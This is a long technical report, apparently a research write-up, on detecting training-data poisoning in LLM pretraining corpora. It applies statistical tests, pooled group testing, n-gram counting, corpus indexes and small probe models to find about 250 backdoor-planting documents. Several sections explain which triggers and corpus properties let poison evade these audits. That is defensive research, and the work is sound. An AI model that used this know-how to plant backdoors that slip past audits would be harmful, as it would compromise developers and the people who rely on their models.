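Presence detection requires only one poisoned document to score at the top of the clean range. Separating the poison requires a typical poisoned document to score high enough that clean documents at that level don't outnumber the poisoned ones. Exact recovery requires even the lowest-scoring of the 250 poisoned documents to score higher than all 10 billion clean ones. The required shift is then √(2 ln N) + √(2 ln K), compared with √(2 ln N) − √(2 ln K) for presence detection.

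Removing enough poison to prevent a backdoor can take a smaller shift than any of these. If a developer deletes the 1% of documents with the highest scores, a shift of 2.6 is enough to remove 60% of the poison, leaving 100 poisoned documents on average. If the developer deletes 8.4%, as O'Brien and colleagues did, a shift of 1.6 is enough. A developer could therefore prevent a backdoor without being able to tell that there had been an attack.

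### Finite corpora and growing ones

The boundaries describe the limit as N goes to infinity, and they are only a rough guide even when N is 10 billion. At a shift of 3.5, an auditor who uses the highest score and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm has about a 10% chance of detecting 250 poisoned documents. The chance rises to about 50% at a shift of 4.0 and 95% at 4.55.

Higher criticism has the same problem. In their 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin calculate a case where 100,000 of 10 billion scores are shifted by about 1.5. The shifted scores are detectable in theory, but the expected excess at the most informative level is only 2.29 standard deviations, below their threshold of 2.50.

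The next table shows how the theoretical shifts change when the corpus grows and the number of poisoned documents stays at 250.

| Documents | β | Presence detection | Separating most of the poison | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 0.66 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 260 million | 0.72 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.76 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.80 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.8 |

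As N grows, β approaches 1 and the required shift rises slowly. If the corpus grows from 10 billion documents to a trillion, an auditor who samples at random must read 100 times as many documents. An auditor who scores every document must still process the whole corpus, but needs a shift only about 0.65 larger. Averaging several independent scores of equal quality and rescaling the result multiplies the shift by the square root of their number, so a second, equally good detector would more than cover the difference if its errors were independent of the first's.

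### When clean scores are not normal

These calculations require the auditor to know how often clean documents get scores so high that they occur once in a billion documents or less. Suppose the standard deviation of clean scores is 1.1 but the auditor believes it is 1. The auditor then expects 16 clean documents to score above 5.92, but about 370 do, which is more than the total number of poisoned documents.

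Higher criticism is even more sensitive. In the example with 50,000 poisoned documents, 310 of them scored above 5. If the standard deviation of clean scores were 1.01 instead of 1, about 830 extra clean documents would also score above 5. Even a corpus with no poison would then have an HCᵢ above 15.

An auditor with 10 billion scores can measure the standard deviation very precisely, but the shape of the upper tail is harder to estimate. The web is full of harmless oddities, such as word lists, broken code and machine-translated product pages. Suppose one clean document in a million belongs to a type that scores just like poison. The corpus then contains 10,000 of these documents and 250 poisoned ones. At a shift of 5.92, about 5,000 harmless oddities and 125 poisoned documents would score above 5.92.

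A heavier tail also moves the boundary. Donoho and Jin give formulas for scores that follow a Laplace distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially, much more slowly than a normal distribution's. In the reference case, the shift needed for presence detection rises from 3.5 standard deviations to 8.5. An auditor who uses only the highest score needs a shift of 12.4 standard deviations.

A test for 250 poisoned documents has to use the extreme tail, because chance variation would hide an excess at more ordinary levels. About 62,500 clean documents have p-values below 6 in a million, and that number varies by about 250 from chance alone. Even if every poisoned document also had a p-value below that level, the excess would be only one standard deviation. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) confirms the general result that higher criticism cannot detect very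 rare signals, at any strength within the model, if it leaves out too many of the smallest p-values.

### Copies and templates

The theory also assumes that scores are independent, but web pages are often copied. A strange page with 1,000 copies produces 1,000 high scores. Deduplication removes exact copies but leaves many pages built from the same template.

*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) studies series of numbers in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated. Higher criticism then performs as if each block of correlated values were a single value. If documents came in such blocks of 1,000, the test would perform as if the 10 billion scores were only 10 million. According to Li and Fithian, even slight correlations can cause far too many false alarms if the auditor uses thresholds meant for independent scores.

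The highest score is much safer to use. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the auditor can set the threshold at a p-value of 0.05/N, which works however the scores depend on one another. The test loses almost no power this way, because assuming independent scores would give nearly the same threshold. But the auditor still has to know the tail well enough to find the score with that p-value.

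Some results are more encouraging. Clarke and Hall (2009), in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, found that when tails are light, dependence matters less as the number of tests grows, because neighbouring scores rarely reach extreme values together. With very heavy tails, false alarms come in clusters. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, proved that with light tails, perfect recovery remains possible above the paper's signal-strength boundary under arbitrary dependence. Clarke and Hall's result applies poorly to a web corpus, however, because their model gives each score some variation of its own, while near-identical pages get near-identical scores whatever the tail.

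### Learning the clean distribution from data

One remedy is to estimate the distribution of clean scores from the corpus itself, which statisticians call an empirical null. The 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion barely affect the estimate. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) shows that this method loses almost no power if clean scores are normal with an unknown mean and standard deviation and K is much smaller than N/ln N. In the reference case, N/ln N is 434 million.

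The weak point is the assumption that clean scores are normally distributed. Donoho and Jin's review gives an example from a leukaemia study of 3,571 genes. They standardised the scores and assumed that those of irrelevant genes were normally distributed, and higher criticism gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they shuffled the data to see what chance would produce, the p-value was about 0.01, or 200 times larger. Both results are significant, but a discrepancy of that size would matter a great deal to an auditor who relies on events with a probability of one in a billion.

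Conformal p-values avoid assumptions about the shape. The auditor scores n documents known to be clean and compares every other document with them:

p = (1 + number of reference documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that an auditor can use conformal p-values to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged documents that are clean. The guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, so an unlucky set can give too many false alarms. The paper also offers a version that protects against this but sometimes has less statistical power.

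The larger problem is the size of the reference set. With n reference documents, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however suspicious the document. Suppose the auditor has a million reference documents and wants at most 10% of flags to be wrong. A formula in Deng and Fu's *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) implies that the standard procedure must then flag at least 100,000 documents or none. With only 250 poisoned documents to find, it will normally flag none. Deng and Fu show that adding random numbers to the p-values removes this minimum but is not generally a substitute for a larger reference set.

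Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, calculate that an auditor needs roughly N/(αk) reference documents to do about as well as someone who knows the clean distribution. Here N is the number of documents in the corpus, α is the permitted false discovery rate, and k is the number of poisoned documents that such a person could detect. With α at 10%, the auditor needs 400 million reference documents if all 250 poisoned documents are detectable, and 100 billion, ten times the size of the corpus, if only one is.

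Nobody has 400 million web documents that are known to be clean. A random sample of that size from the corpus would contain about 10 of the 250 poisoned documents, which would raise the p-values of the other 240 too much for the procedure to flag them. An older crawl might be free of this attack, but changes in web text over time would cause the same problem here as in the Conformal Separability Test.

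*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports similar limits for a related audit, which uses the theory of sparse mixtures to detect whether a language model has trained on a test's questions. One of its methods certifies a minimum share of contaminated questions without assumptions about the distribution of scores, but it never produced a certificate at the sample sizes tested.

### Reading from the top of the list

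An auditor can avoid most of these problems by ranking all documents by score and reading those at the top. This does not require p-values, and a smaller shift is enough because the reader adds information that the scores lack. At a shift of 2.5, a reader who recognises every poisoned document has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 in the top 10,000. At a shift of about 1.5, the same chance requires reading the top million documents, compared with 119 million under random sampling.

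Harmless oddities and copied pages then take time to read but do not cause a false alarm. The 10,000 oddities in the example above would add at most 10,000 documents to the list, about a month of work for one person. But if the reader finds nothing, the auditor has to know the shift to judge how reassuring that is. For a kind of poison that the detector was not built to recognise, the shift may be zero, and the top of the list is then no better than a random sample.

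## Pooled testing: how few tests are needed, and what a pool of text can be

In all the methods so far, an inspector or a detector judges documents one at a time. Pooled testing, also called group testing, checks a group of items with a single test. With an ideal test, it can find 250 target items among 10 billion in about 7,000 tests. Laboratories have a blood test that comes close to this ideal, but a similar test for text is much harder to find.

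### Dorfman's scheme

During the Second World War, the United States screened conscripts for syphilis with a blood test. The disease was rare, so nearly every test came back negative. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. If the result is negative, no one in the pool has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each member of the pool separately.

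Suppose that 10 of 1,000 men are infected. With pools of 10, the laboratory tests 100 mixtures. At most 10 are positive, and testing each man in those pools takes at most 100 more tests, so the total is at most 200 instead of 1,000. Pools of 5 would need up to 250 tests because there are more pools, and pools of 20 would also need up to 250 because each positive pool contains more men to test individually.

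*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) gives the best pool size as √(N/K), which requires at most 2√(NK) tests. In the reference case, this means pools of 6,325 documents and about 3.2 million tests, 3,200 times fewer than testing every document separately.

Dorfman's scheme was also the most common form of pooled testing during the Covid-19 pandemic. The University of Cambridge, for example, pooled samples from "social bubbles" of about eight students. Aldridge and colleagues consider the scheme quite effective when roughly 2% to 25% of people are infected. For much rarer defects, other schemes need far fewer tests.

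### Halving the pool, or fixing the pools in advance

The tester can test half of a positive pool instead of testing every member. If that half is negative, the other half must contain a defective item and doesn't need its own test. The tester then halves the part known to contain a defective item, and repeats until one item is left. In a pool of 16 with one defective item, this takes four tests.

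An auditor could start with the whole corpus, find one poisoned document by repeatedly halving the pool, set that document aside and start again. Each round takes at most 35 tests in the reference case, and finding all 250 documents takes at most 8,751. But the first tests in most rounds are wasted, because a pool of several billion documents is almost certain to test positive.

A variant of a method by Frank Hwang avoids this by first dividing the corpus into K equal parts. In the reference case, the parts are 250 pools of 40 million documents, with an average of one poisoned document each. Halving then takes at most 27 tests per poisoned document, plus one test per pool to confirm that nothing is left, for a total of at most 7,000 tests.

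Halving is slow if each test takes a long time, because the auditor has to wait for one result before choosing the next pool. The auditor can instead fix all the pools in advance and run the tests in parallel. Suppose an auditor sets up 12,000 pools and puts each document into about 33 of them at random. If 250 documents are poisoned, about half the pools are negative. The auditor then clears every document that is in at least one negative pool. A clean document remains uncleared only if all 33 of its pools are positive, which has a probability of about 1 in 2³³, or 1 in 9 billion. The remaining documents should therefore be the 250 poisoned ones and about one clean one.

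The auditor can use fewer tests by also inferring that a document is poisoned when it is the only uncleared one in a positive pool. A formula for large corpora then gives about 9,100 tests. These designs have a small chance of failing. A fixed design guaranteed to identify the 250 poisoned documents by clearing all the others would need more than 54,000 tests.

### The smallest possible number of tests

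No scheme can do much better than Hwang's. A series of T yes-or-no tests has 2ᵀ possible sets of results, and each possible set of poisoned documents must produce a different one. The number of ways to choose K documents from N is the binomial coefficient C(N, K), so

T ≥ log₂ C(N, K) ≈ K log₂(N/K) + 1.44K

This counting bound means that finding 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion takes at least 6,669 tests, or about 27 per poisoned document. With 10 fewer tests, an auditor would have at most about a 0.1% chance of identifying all the poisoned documents correctly.

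The bound grows slowly with corpus size. If the corpus were 100 times larger and still contained 250 poisoned documents, the bound would rise by only about 1,660 tests.

To reach the bound, each yes-or-no test must provide the maximum of one bit of information, which happens only if both results are equally likely. If each document enters a pool with probability p, the pool is negative with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting this to one half gives p ≈ 0.69/K, which is 0.28% for 250 poisoned documents. The best pools in the reference case therefore contain about 28 million documents. A pool of 1,000 documents has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being positive, so testing it provides about 0.0004 bits.

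The next table compares the schemes in the reference case. Its last column counts a document again each time it enters another pool.

| Scheme | Tests | Document placements |
|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Dorfman, pools of 6,325 | 3.2 million | 10 billion |
| Halving, starting from the whole corpus | 8,751 | 5 trillion |
| Halving, starting from 250 pools | 7,000 | 30 billion |
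| Fixed pools | 12,000 | 330 billion |

### When the number of poisoned documents is unknown

These pool sizes assume that the auditor knows K. If the corpus had 50,000 poisoned documents, a pool of 28 million would contain about 140 of them, so every test would be positive and the auditor would learn nothing about where they are.

Pooled tests can also estimate K, the number of poisoned documents. The auditor tests random pools of increasing size, each perhaps twice as large as the last. Small pools mostly test negative and large ones mostly test positive, so the auditor can estimate K from the size at which the results switch. Doubling the size each time covers the whole range in about 33 tests for a corpus of 10 billion documents. Aldridge and colleagues describe adaptive methods that need even fewer tests, because each result narrows the range of sizes worth trying.

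Running more tests at the same pool size gives a more precise estimate of the number of poisoned documents. If the auditor tests 100 random pools of 28 million documents each, about 50 are positive when the corpus has 250 poisoned documents, and about 24 when it has 100. An auditor who sets the cutoff at 37 positives would confuse the two cases less than 1% of the time. Making the same distinction with the acceptance plan required reading 620 million documents. Detecting whether the corpus has any poisoned documents is even easier, because one test of the whole corpus would be enough.

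### When tests make mistakes

If real tests give the wrong result 11% of the time, whether or not the pool contains a poisoned document, each test provides at most half a bit of information and the minimum number of tests doubles to about 13,300. A wrong result can also do more damage than an inspector's mistake about a single document, because in Dorfman's scheme one false negative clears every document in the pool, including the poisoned one.

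Putting each document in several pools reduces this risk. The auditor then judges a document by the share of its pools that test positive, rather than clearing it after one negative result. If tests are wrong 11% of the time, about 89% of a poisoned document's pools should test positive, compared with about half of a clean document's, so with enough pools the auditor can tell them apart.

Dilution causes a different kind of error. Even in Dorfman's time, one could object that a lot of healthy blood might dilute the sign of infection until the test missed it. In the standard mathematical model of dilution, each defective item has a fixed probability of not affecting the test. If that probability is 20%, a pool tests negative 20% of the time when it contains one defective item and 4% of the time when it contains two.

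In that model, adding clean items to a pool does not affect the test. Aldridge and colleagues call this property "only defects matter", and many of the results for noisy tests depend on it. In some cases without it, no scheme can stay within a constant multiple of the counting bound. For example, some tests turn positive only when defective items exceed a certain share of the pool, and one poisoned document is a very small share of a pool of 28 million.

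### What makes pooling worthwhile

Pooling saves money only if a pooled test costs about as much as a test of one item and is positive whenever the pool contains at least one defective item.

Blood meets both conditions reasonably well in small pools. The laboratory runs one test per tube, whether it holds blood from one person or ten, and a sensitive enough test can still detect the infection after tenfold dilution. Mixing the samples takes some work, but much less than testing them.

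For text, the first condition fails if the test has to read every document in the pool, and schemes that are nearly perfect for blood would then waste money. The cost would depend on the number of documents read, shown in the last column of the table above, not on the number of tests. Halving from 250 pools uses only 7,000 tests but reads 30 billion documents, three times as many as reading each document once. The fixed design reads 33 times as many.

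### Many documents in one prompt

The most obvious way to pool text is to put many documents into one prompt and ask a language model whether any of them is poisoned. The developer pays for every token the model reads, so the documents cost the same as they would in separate prompts. Pooling saves money only on the instructions and answers, because the model reads the instructions and gives an answer once per prompt instead of once per document.

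Putting 100 documents in each prompt reduces the cost of reading the reference corpus with Claude Haiku 5.5 from $625,000 to about $501,000. This saving of a fifth is worthwhile only if the model keeps at least 80% of its original sensitivity, because an auditor who only needs to find one poisoned document can compensate for lower sensitivity with a larger sample.

Prompts are also far too small for the best pools. A model that accepts a million tokens can read about 1,000 documents of average length at once, but the best pool, at 28 million documents, would fill 28,000 such prompts. With pools limited to 1,000 documents, an auditor needs at least 10 million tests to include every document in the corpus once.

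Several studies suggest that pooling would lower sensitivity. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three small open models on toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked the models for the numbers of the harmful ones. The models caught 94% to 98% of toxic comments when they judged them one at a time. They caught a smaller share in longer prompts, and the share kept falling as the prompts grew. Harmful sentences were generally easier to find near the beginning of the prompt, and openly abusive sentences were easier to find than veiled ones.

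Reading sentences together did bring the share that models flagged closer to the true share. Models given one sentence at a time flagged far too many, and on the toxic comments at most 47% of their flags were correct. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones. Harmful sentences made up at least 1% of the text in their tests, which is 400,000 times the prevalence in the reference case.

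Larger and newer models do much better at finding a planted item in a long text. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models now get close to the top score on RULER, a standard test of long-context ability, but not on OOLONG, which joins many small classification tasks into one long document and asks about the combined results. Looking for poison is more like OOLONG, because the model doesn't know what the planted item looks like and has to judge every document.

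*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. Many did well on the basic tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, but the performance of all of them fell sharply as the tasks became harder. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), longer inputs reduced accuracy most on questions that required combining several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B, a large open model, answered 93% of these questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of text and 61% with 200,000.

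Making models better at finding evidence in the prompt may not solve this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Two small models answered less accurately even when they could retrieve all the evidence. Developers have since released stronger models than these, so an auditor should measure sensitivity with the model and prompt length they plan to use.

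Pooling could also expose some poisoned documents that look suspicious only next to one another, but the auditor would first have to find a way to group similar documents. If the auditor instead divides the reference corpus at random into 10 million prompts of 1,000 documents, the chance that even one prompt contains two or more poisoned documents is about 0.3%.

### Averaged embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the content of a text. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings. An auditor could average the embeddings of many documents and test whether the average looks unusual. This would be the closest equivalent to mixing blood samples.

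Averaging a measure over a pool makes a poisoned document harder to detect. Suppose the document differs from clean ones by 6 standard deviations. In a pool of 100 documents, it shifts the average by only 0.06 of those standard deviations. But the averages of clean pools vary less than single documents do, by a factor of √100, or 10, so the poisoned pool stands out by 0.6 standard deviations of the pool average. In general, a document that stands out by μ standard deviations makes a pool of m documents stand out by μ/√m.

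A shift of 0.6 is much too small to detect at this prevalence. With pools of 100, the auditor would have 100 million averages, about 250 of which would include a poisoned document, and the detection boundary from the previous section would be at a shift of about 2.7. Even pools of four would be too large, because they reduce the shift from 6 to 3 and the boundary is at about 3.3. In a pool of 28 million, the shift would be 0.001.

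Averaging also saves almost no computation, because the developer has to compute an embedding for every document first, and scoring each document separately then takes very little extra work. The auditor could avoid dilution by keeping the highest score in each pool instead of the average, but that requires scoring every document.

### Counting what documents share

Tests that use prompts or averages look for a single odd document among many. Another approach is to look for something that many poisoned documents share. If all 250 poisoned documents contain the same trigger string, that string appears in at least 250 documents, no matter how much clean text the corpus contains.

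The simplest version is a table of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. A program goes through the corpus once and records how many documents contain each sequence. The table can become larger than the corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of all five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Counting all lengths, they found at least 2 quadrillion different sequences in 5 trillion tokens.

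A sketch is a compressed table that gives approximate counts. One common type, the count-min sketch, has several rows of counters. For each n-gram, a formula called a hash function selects one counter in each row, and the program adds one to each selected counter. Different n-grams sometimes share a counter, which can make a count too high but never too low. To estimate an n-gram's count, the program takes the smallest of its counters, because other n-grams have added the least to that one.

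This is a fixed pooling design for strings. Each counter is a pool of all the n-grams assigned to it, and each n-gram is in several pools. A low count in any of those pools shows that the n-gram is not common, just as one negative blood pool clears all its members. Adding to a counter takes the same work however many n-grams share it, so the first condition for pooling holds. The second also holds, because the other n-grams can only raise the count.

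For the reference corpus, a sketch with five rows of 1.1 trillion counters each would take about 11 terabytes at two bytes per counter. Under the standard error bound, the sketch has a less than 1% chance of overstating any given n-gram's count by more than 25. A second pass through the corpus can then count the promising n-grams exactly.

Near-duplicate detection compares whole documents instead of single strings. In MinHash, a common method, a program splits each document into overlapping n-grams, applies a hash function to each n-gram and keeps the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, defined as the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together. The program repeats this with many hash functions and compares only documents that agree on a whole group of values, which avoids comparing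 all 5 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs.

With 14 groups of eight values, for example, the method pairs up two documents about 92% of the time if their similarity is 80%, but less than 0.1% of the time if it is 30%. It would therefore catch an attacker who copied one text 250 times with small changes, and ordinary removal of near-duplicates might then leave only one copy. The method would miss the machine-written declarations of Hu and colleagues, because the wording of those declarations varies too much.

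### Searching an indexed corpus

If an auditor already knows or suspects a trigger string, a corpus index can find every document that contains it without rereading the corpus, so the auditor doesn't need a table of counts.

Infini-gram uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to one another in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, and their places in the list give the count. Doubling the corpus adds only about one step to each search.

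Liu, Min and colleagues built such an index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and counting a string takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. At the same rates, indexing the reference corpus would take 70 terabytes of disk space and about two weeks on one machine.

A compressed index takes less space but is slower to search. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) store only some of the positions and recover the rest when needed, which reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, a little more than the reference corpus would contain at four bytes per token. This took 50 days on one machine and would have taken 19 hours on 75. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and retrieving 3,000 bytes of a document takes up to 4.5 seconds.

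Both indexes find only exact matches, so an attacker who varies the wording slightly can avoid them. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also searches for similar phrases, with words replaced, added or left out. It builds up the phrase one word at a time and discards any variant that does not occur in the corpus, because the number of variants would otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the phrase. The method found test questions in training corpora that exact search had missed.

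The table compares the three systems. The last column scales each index in proportion to the amount of text.

| System | Text indexed | Size of index | Search time | Index for the reference corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | under 20 ms on average | 70 TB |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB | up to 0.4 s for short strings | about 18 TB |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB | 95% of searches within 0.34 ms (exact) or 0.28 s (similar) | about 157 TB |

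A search in any of these indexes works like a single test of all 10 billion documents. Building the index takes a few machine-months at most, and each search after that takes almost no compute. If 250 documents contain a known trigger, an auditor can find all of them within seconds and remove them, which achieves full localisation.

### Where a suspected trigger could come from

If a random sample turns up a poisoned document, the auditor can search the corpus for every unusual phrase in that document. Searching for a thousand phrases would take infini-gram about 20 seconds.

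A search can also start from a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. An answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to 10 documents for each.

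Suppose a backdoored agent downloads a script from an address nobody recognises. A developer could paste the command into a tool that searches the training corpus for matching text, and might quickly find documents that taught the agent to run it. But the matching text may not have caused the behaviour, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out. This method also works only after someone has noticed the agent misbehaving.

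Small changes to the text make tracing harder. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable and function names. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, because most of these contained no changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name breaks a long passage into short pieces that also appear in many other documents. An investigator should therefore search for short, distinctive pieces as well as whole passages.

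### Looking for an unknown trigger

Without a suspected string, the auditor has to search the table of counts for strings that appear in a few hundred documents. But a very large number of harmless strings appear that often too, including surnames, product codes, quotations, error messages, and footers from small websites.

A trigger that appears once in each of 250 documents is one of many strings that occur about that often. Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how many. Word and phrase frequencies approximately follow this law, under which the r-th most common string occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r^δ, where the exponent δ is near or somewhat above 1. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about 600 million strings of a given length occur between 200 and 300 times if the exponent is 1, and about 56 million do if it is 1.2.

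The auditor can narrow the list by keeping only strings that appear on many unrelated sites. This would remove most strings that come from a website's template, because most of them appear on only one site, but it would also remove the trigger of an attacker who published everything on one site. Comparing the counts with those from an older crawl would remove strings that have been around for years, but not the many harmless new ones.

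Another clue is that poisoned documents may share two separate strings, such as a trigger and the attacker's address. If two unrelated strings each appear in 250 of 10 billion documents, the expected number of documents containing both is about 0.000006, so finding 250 cannot be a coincidence. But strings can appear together for many innocent reasons, such as templates, copied recipes, software licences and press releases, so someone still has to read the documents.

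A language model could do this reading. For each of 600 million strings, it might be given five short excerpts from different documents and judge whether they have an innocent reason to share the string. At 600 tokens per string, including instructions, this would cost about $20,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5, much less than the cost of reading the whole corpus. The model would also be given excerpts from several poisoned documents side by side. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag 600,000 harmless strings. The rate would have to be about one in a million to leave 600, which a person could check in a few days.

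Counts are not useful if the trigger is a common string. If a phrase already appears in 100,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned ones raise the count by only 0.25%. Chance alone would make a count of that size vary by about 316, which is more than the 250 added. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger contain a company name that appears all over the web, so an auditor would be more likely to find the attacker's address than the trigger. Triggers based on a topic or style may have no shared string to count.

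## Testing pools by training models on them

A model trained on a pool of documents can learn what the poisoned ones have in common, even if an inspector would pass each of those documents. An auditor can therefore test part of the corpus as a pool by training a small model on it and checking that model for a backdoor.

### From pool to verdict

The auditor chooses a pool, which can be the whole corpus, a random part of it, or every document from certain websites, and trains a small model, the probe model, on that pool. The auditor then gives the probe model prompts that might set off a backdoor, and compares its answers with those of a control model trained in the same way on other documents.

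A probe model often needs fine-tuning after pretraining before a backdoor shows. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor rarely showed after pretraining alone, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. After the 4B model with the file-path trigger was fine-tuned on example conversations, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0%. It was 91.3% and 92.7% after two further stages of post-training, so an auditor could probably skip those stages.

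The decision is easy if the backdoor makes a model do something that clean models never do. In the same experiments, models trained without poison never issued the malicious command, with or without a trigger, so a single occurrence would have been strong evidence of poisoning. But the auditor has to find a prompt that elicits the behaviour and recognise it as malicious.

Testing the developer's finished model is a pooled test of the whole corpus and requires no extra training. Probe models are useful because they can reveal poisoning before the expensive training run, and because training them on separate parts of the corpus may show where the poison is.

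### What one test costs

By the 6PD rule, training a model with 600 million parameters on all 10 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²² operations. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token takes 6 × 10²⁴, so training the small model too adds 0.6% to the compute. The table gives the cost for three sizes of probe model, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU.

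| Probe model | Operations | Share of the full run | Cost | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 3.6 × 10²² | 0.6% | $50,000 | 16,700 |
| 4 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 4% | $330,000 | 2,500 |
| 13 billion | 7.8 × 10²³ | 13% | $1.1 million | 770 |

One test with the smallest model would cost less than having Claude Haiku 5.5 read the corpus. But the result might be hard to trust, because the model would train on 16,700 tokens per parameter (last column). Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, and Hu and colleagues trained their smallest on about 170, so neither study shows how a backdoor forms in a small model trained on so many.

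Poisoned documents would also be much further apart. If 250 of them were spread through 10 trillion tokens, the model would train on one every 40 billion tokens on average, compared with about one every billion in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Further clean training weakened one of their backdoors, so the effect of each poisoned document might fade before the model trains on the next.

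The full-size model would have the same long gaps, but it may learn more from each document. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the punctuation trigger succeeded on 2.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 4.0% in the middle one and 10.5% in the largest, and the file-path trigger showed the same trend. So although a backdoor in the probe model is good evidence of poison, a clean probe model does not show that a much larger model would be safe.

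### Why halving the corpus fails

The pooled tests in the previous section turn positive when a pool contains even one defective item. A model usually needs many poisoned documents before it learns a backdoor, so training a model on a pool can miss a small number of them. Mathematicians call this kind of testing threshold group testing, and Peter Damaschke began studying it in 2006.

*Improved non-adaptive algorithms for threshold group testing with a gap* (2020) gives the general definition. A test is positive if the pool has at least u defective items and negative if it has at most ℓ. Between those numbers, the result is arbitrary. The gap, g = u − ℓ − 1, is the number of defective counts for which the result is arbitrary.

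For the simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments, u is 250 and ℓ is 100, which gives a gap of 149. The true gap may be narrower, since nobody has published runs with the numbers in between, and it also depends on the model and the backdoor.

Suppose the auditor splits the reference corpus into two random halves. Each half has about 125 poisoned documents, and there is a 99.8% chance that both have between 101 and 149. The whole corpus would test positive, but both halves might look clean.

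*Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) describes two ways results inside the gap might vary by chance. If positive and negative results are equally likely, both halves look clean a quarter of the time. If the chance of a positive result rises steadily as the number of poisoned documents goes from ℓ to u, a pool with 125 poisoned documents tests positive one time in six, so two such halves both look clean 69% of the time. An auditor can train several models on the same pool with different random seeds. If the results disagree, that would suggest the pool is in the gap.

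A larger attack survives more splits:

| Share of the corpus in the pool | Result with 250 poisoned documents | Result with 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 250: positive | 2,500: positive |
| 1/2 | 125: uncertain | 1,250: positive |
| 1/4 | 63: negative | 625: positive |
| 1/8 | 31: negative | 313: positive |
| 1/16 | 16: negative | 156: uncertain |
| 1/32 | 8: negative | 78: negative |

If the corpus contains 2,500 poisoned documents, the test still works after three halvings, but it does not help the auditor find them. All eight pools test positive if the documents are scattered at random. Halving a pool of blood samples narrows the search because the infected sample is in only one half.

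The results give a rough estimate of how many poisoned documents the corpus contains. If one eighth of the corpus tests positive, that eighth has more than 100 poisoned documents, so the whole corpus has more than about 800. If one thirty-second of the corpus tests negative, it has fewer than about 250, so the whole corpus has fewer than about 8,000.

### Limits of cleverer designs

More elaborate pools can give some information about where the poisoned documents are, but the gap limits their accuracy. Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026) explain in *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* that with a gap of g, the best a tester can guarantee is to miss at most g items and wrongly flag at most g others. With a gap of 149, an auditor could miss 149 of 250 poisoned documents, and those might be enough to form the backdoor.

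Without a gap, the test is almost as informative as an ordinary one. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026) calculate how many tests a common type of random design needs to find every defective item. When defects are rare, the number is the same as for ordinary pooled tests. For thresholds above two, the proof that this many tests are enough relies on a conjecture. The most informative pools contain close to the threshold number of defective items on average, so positive and negative results are about equally likely.

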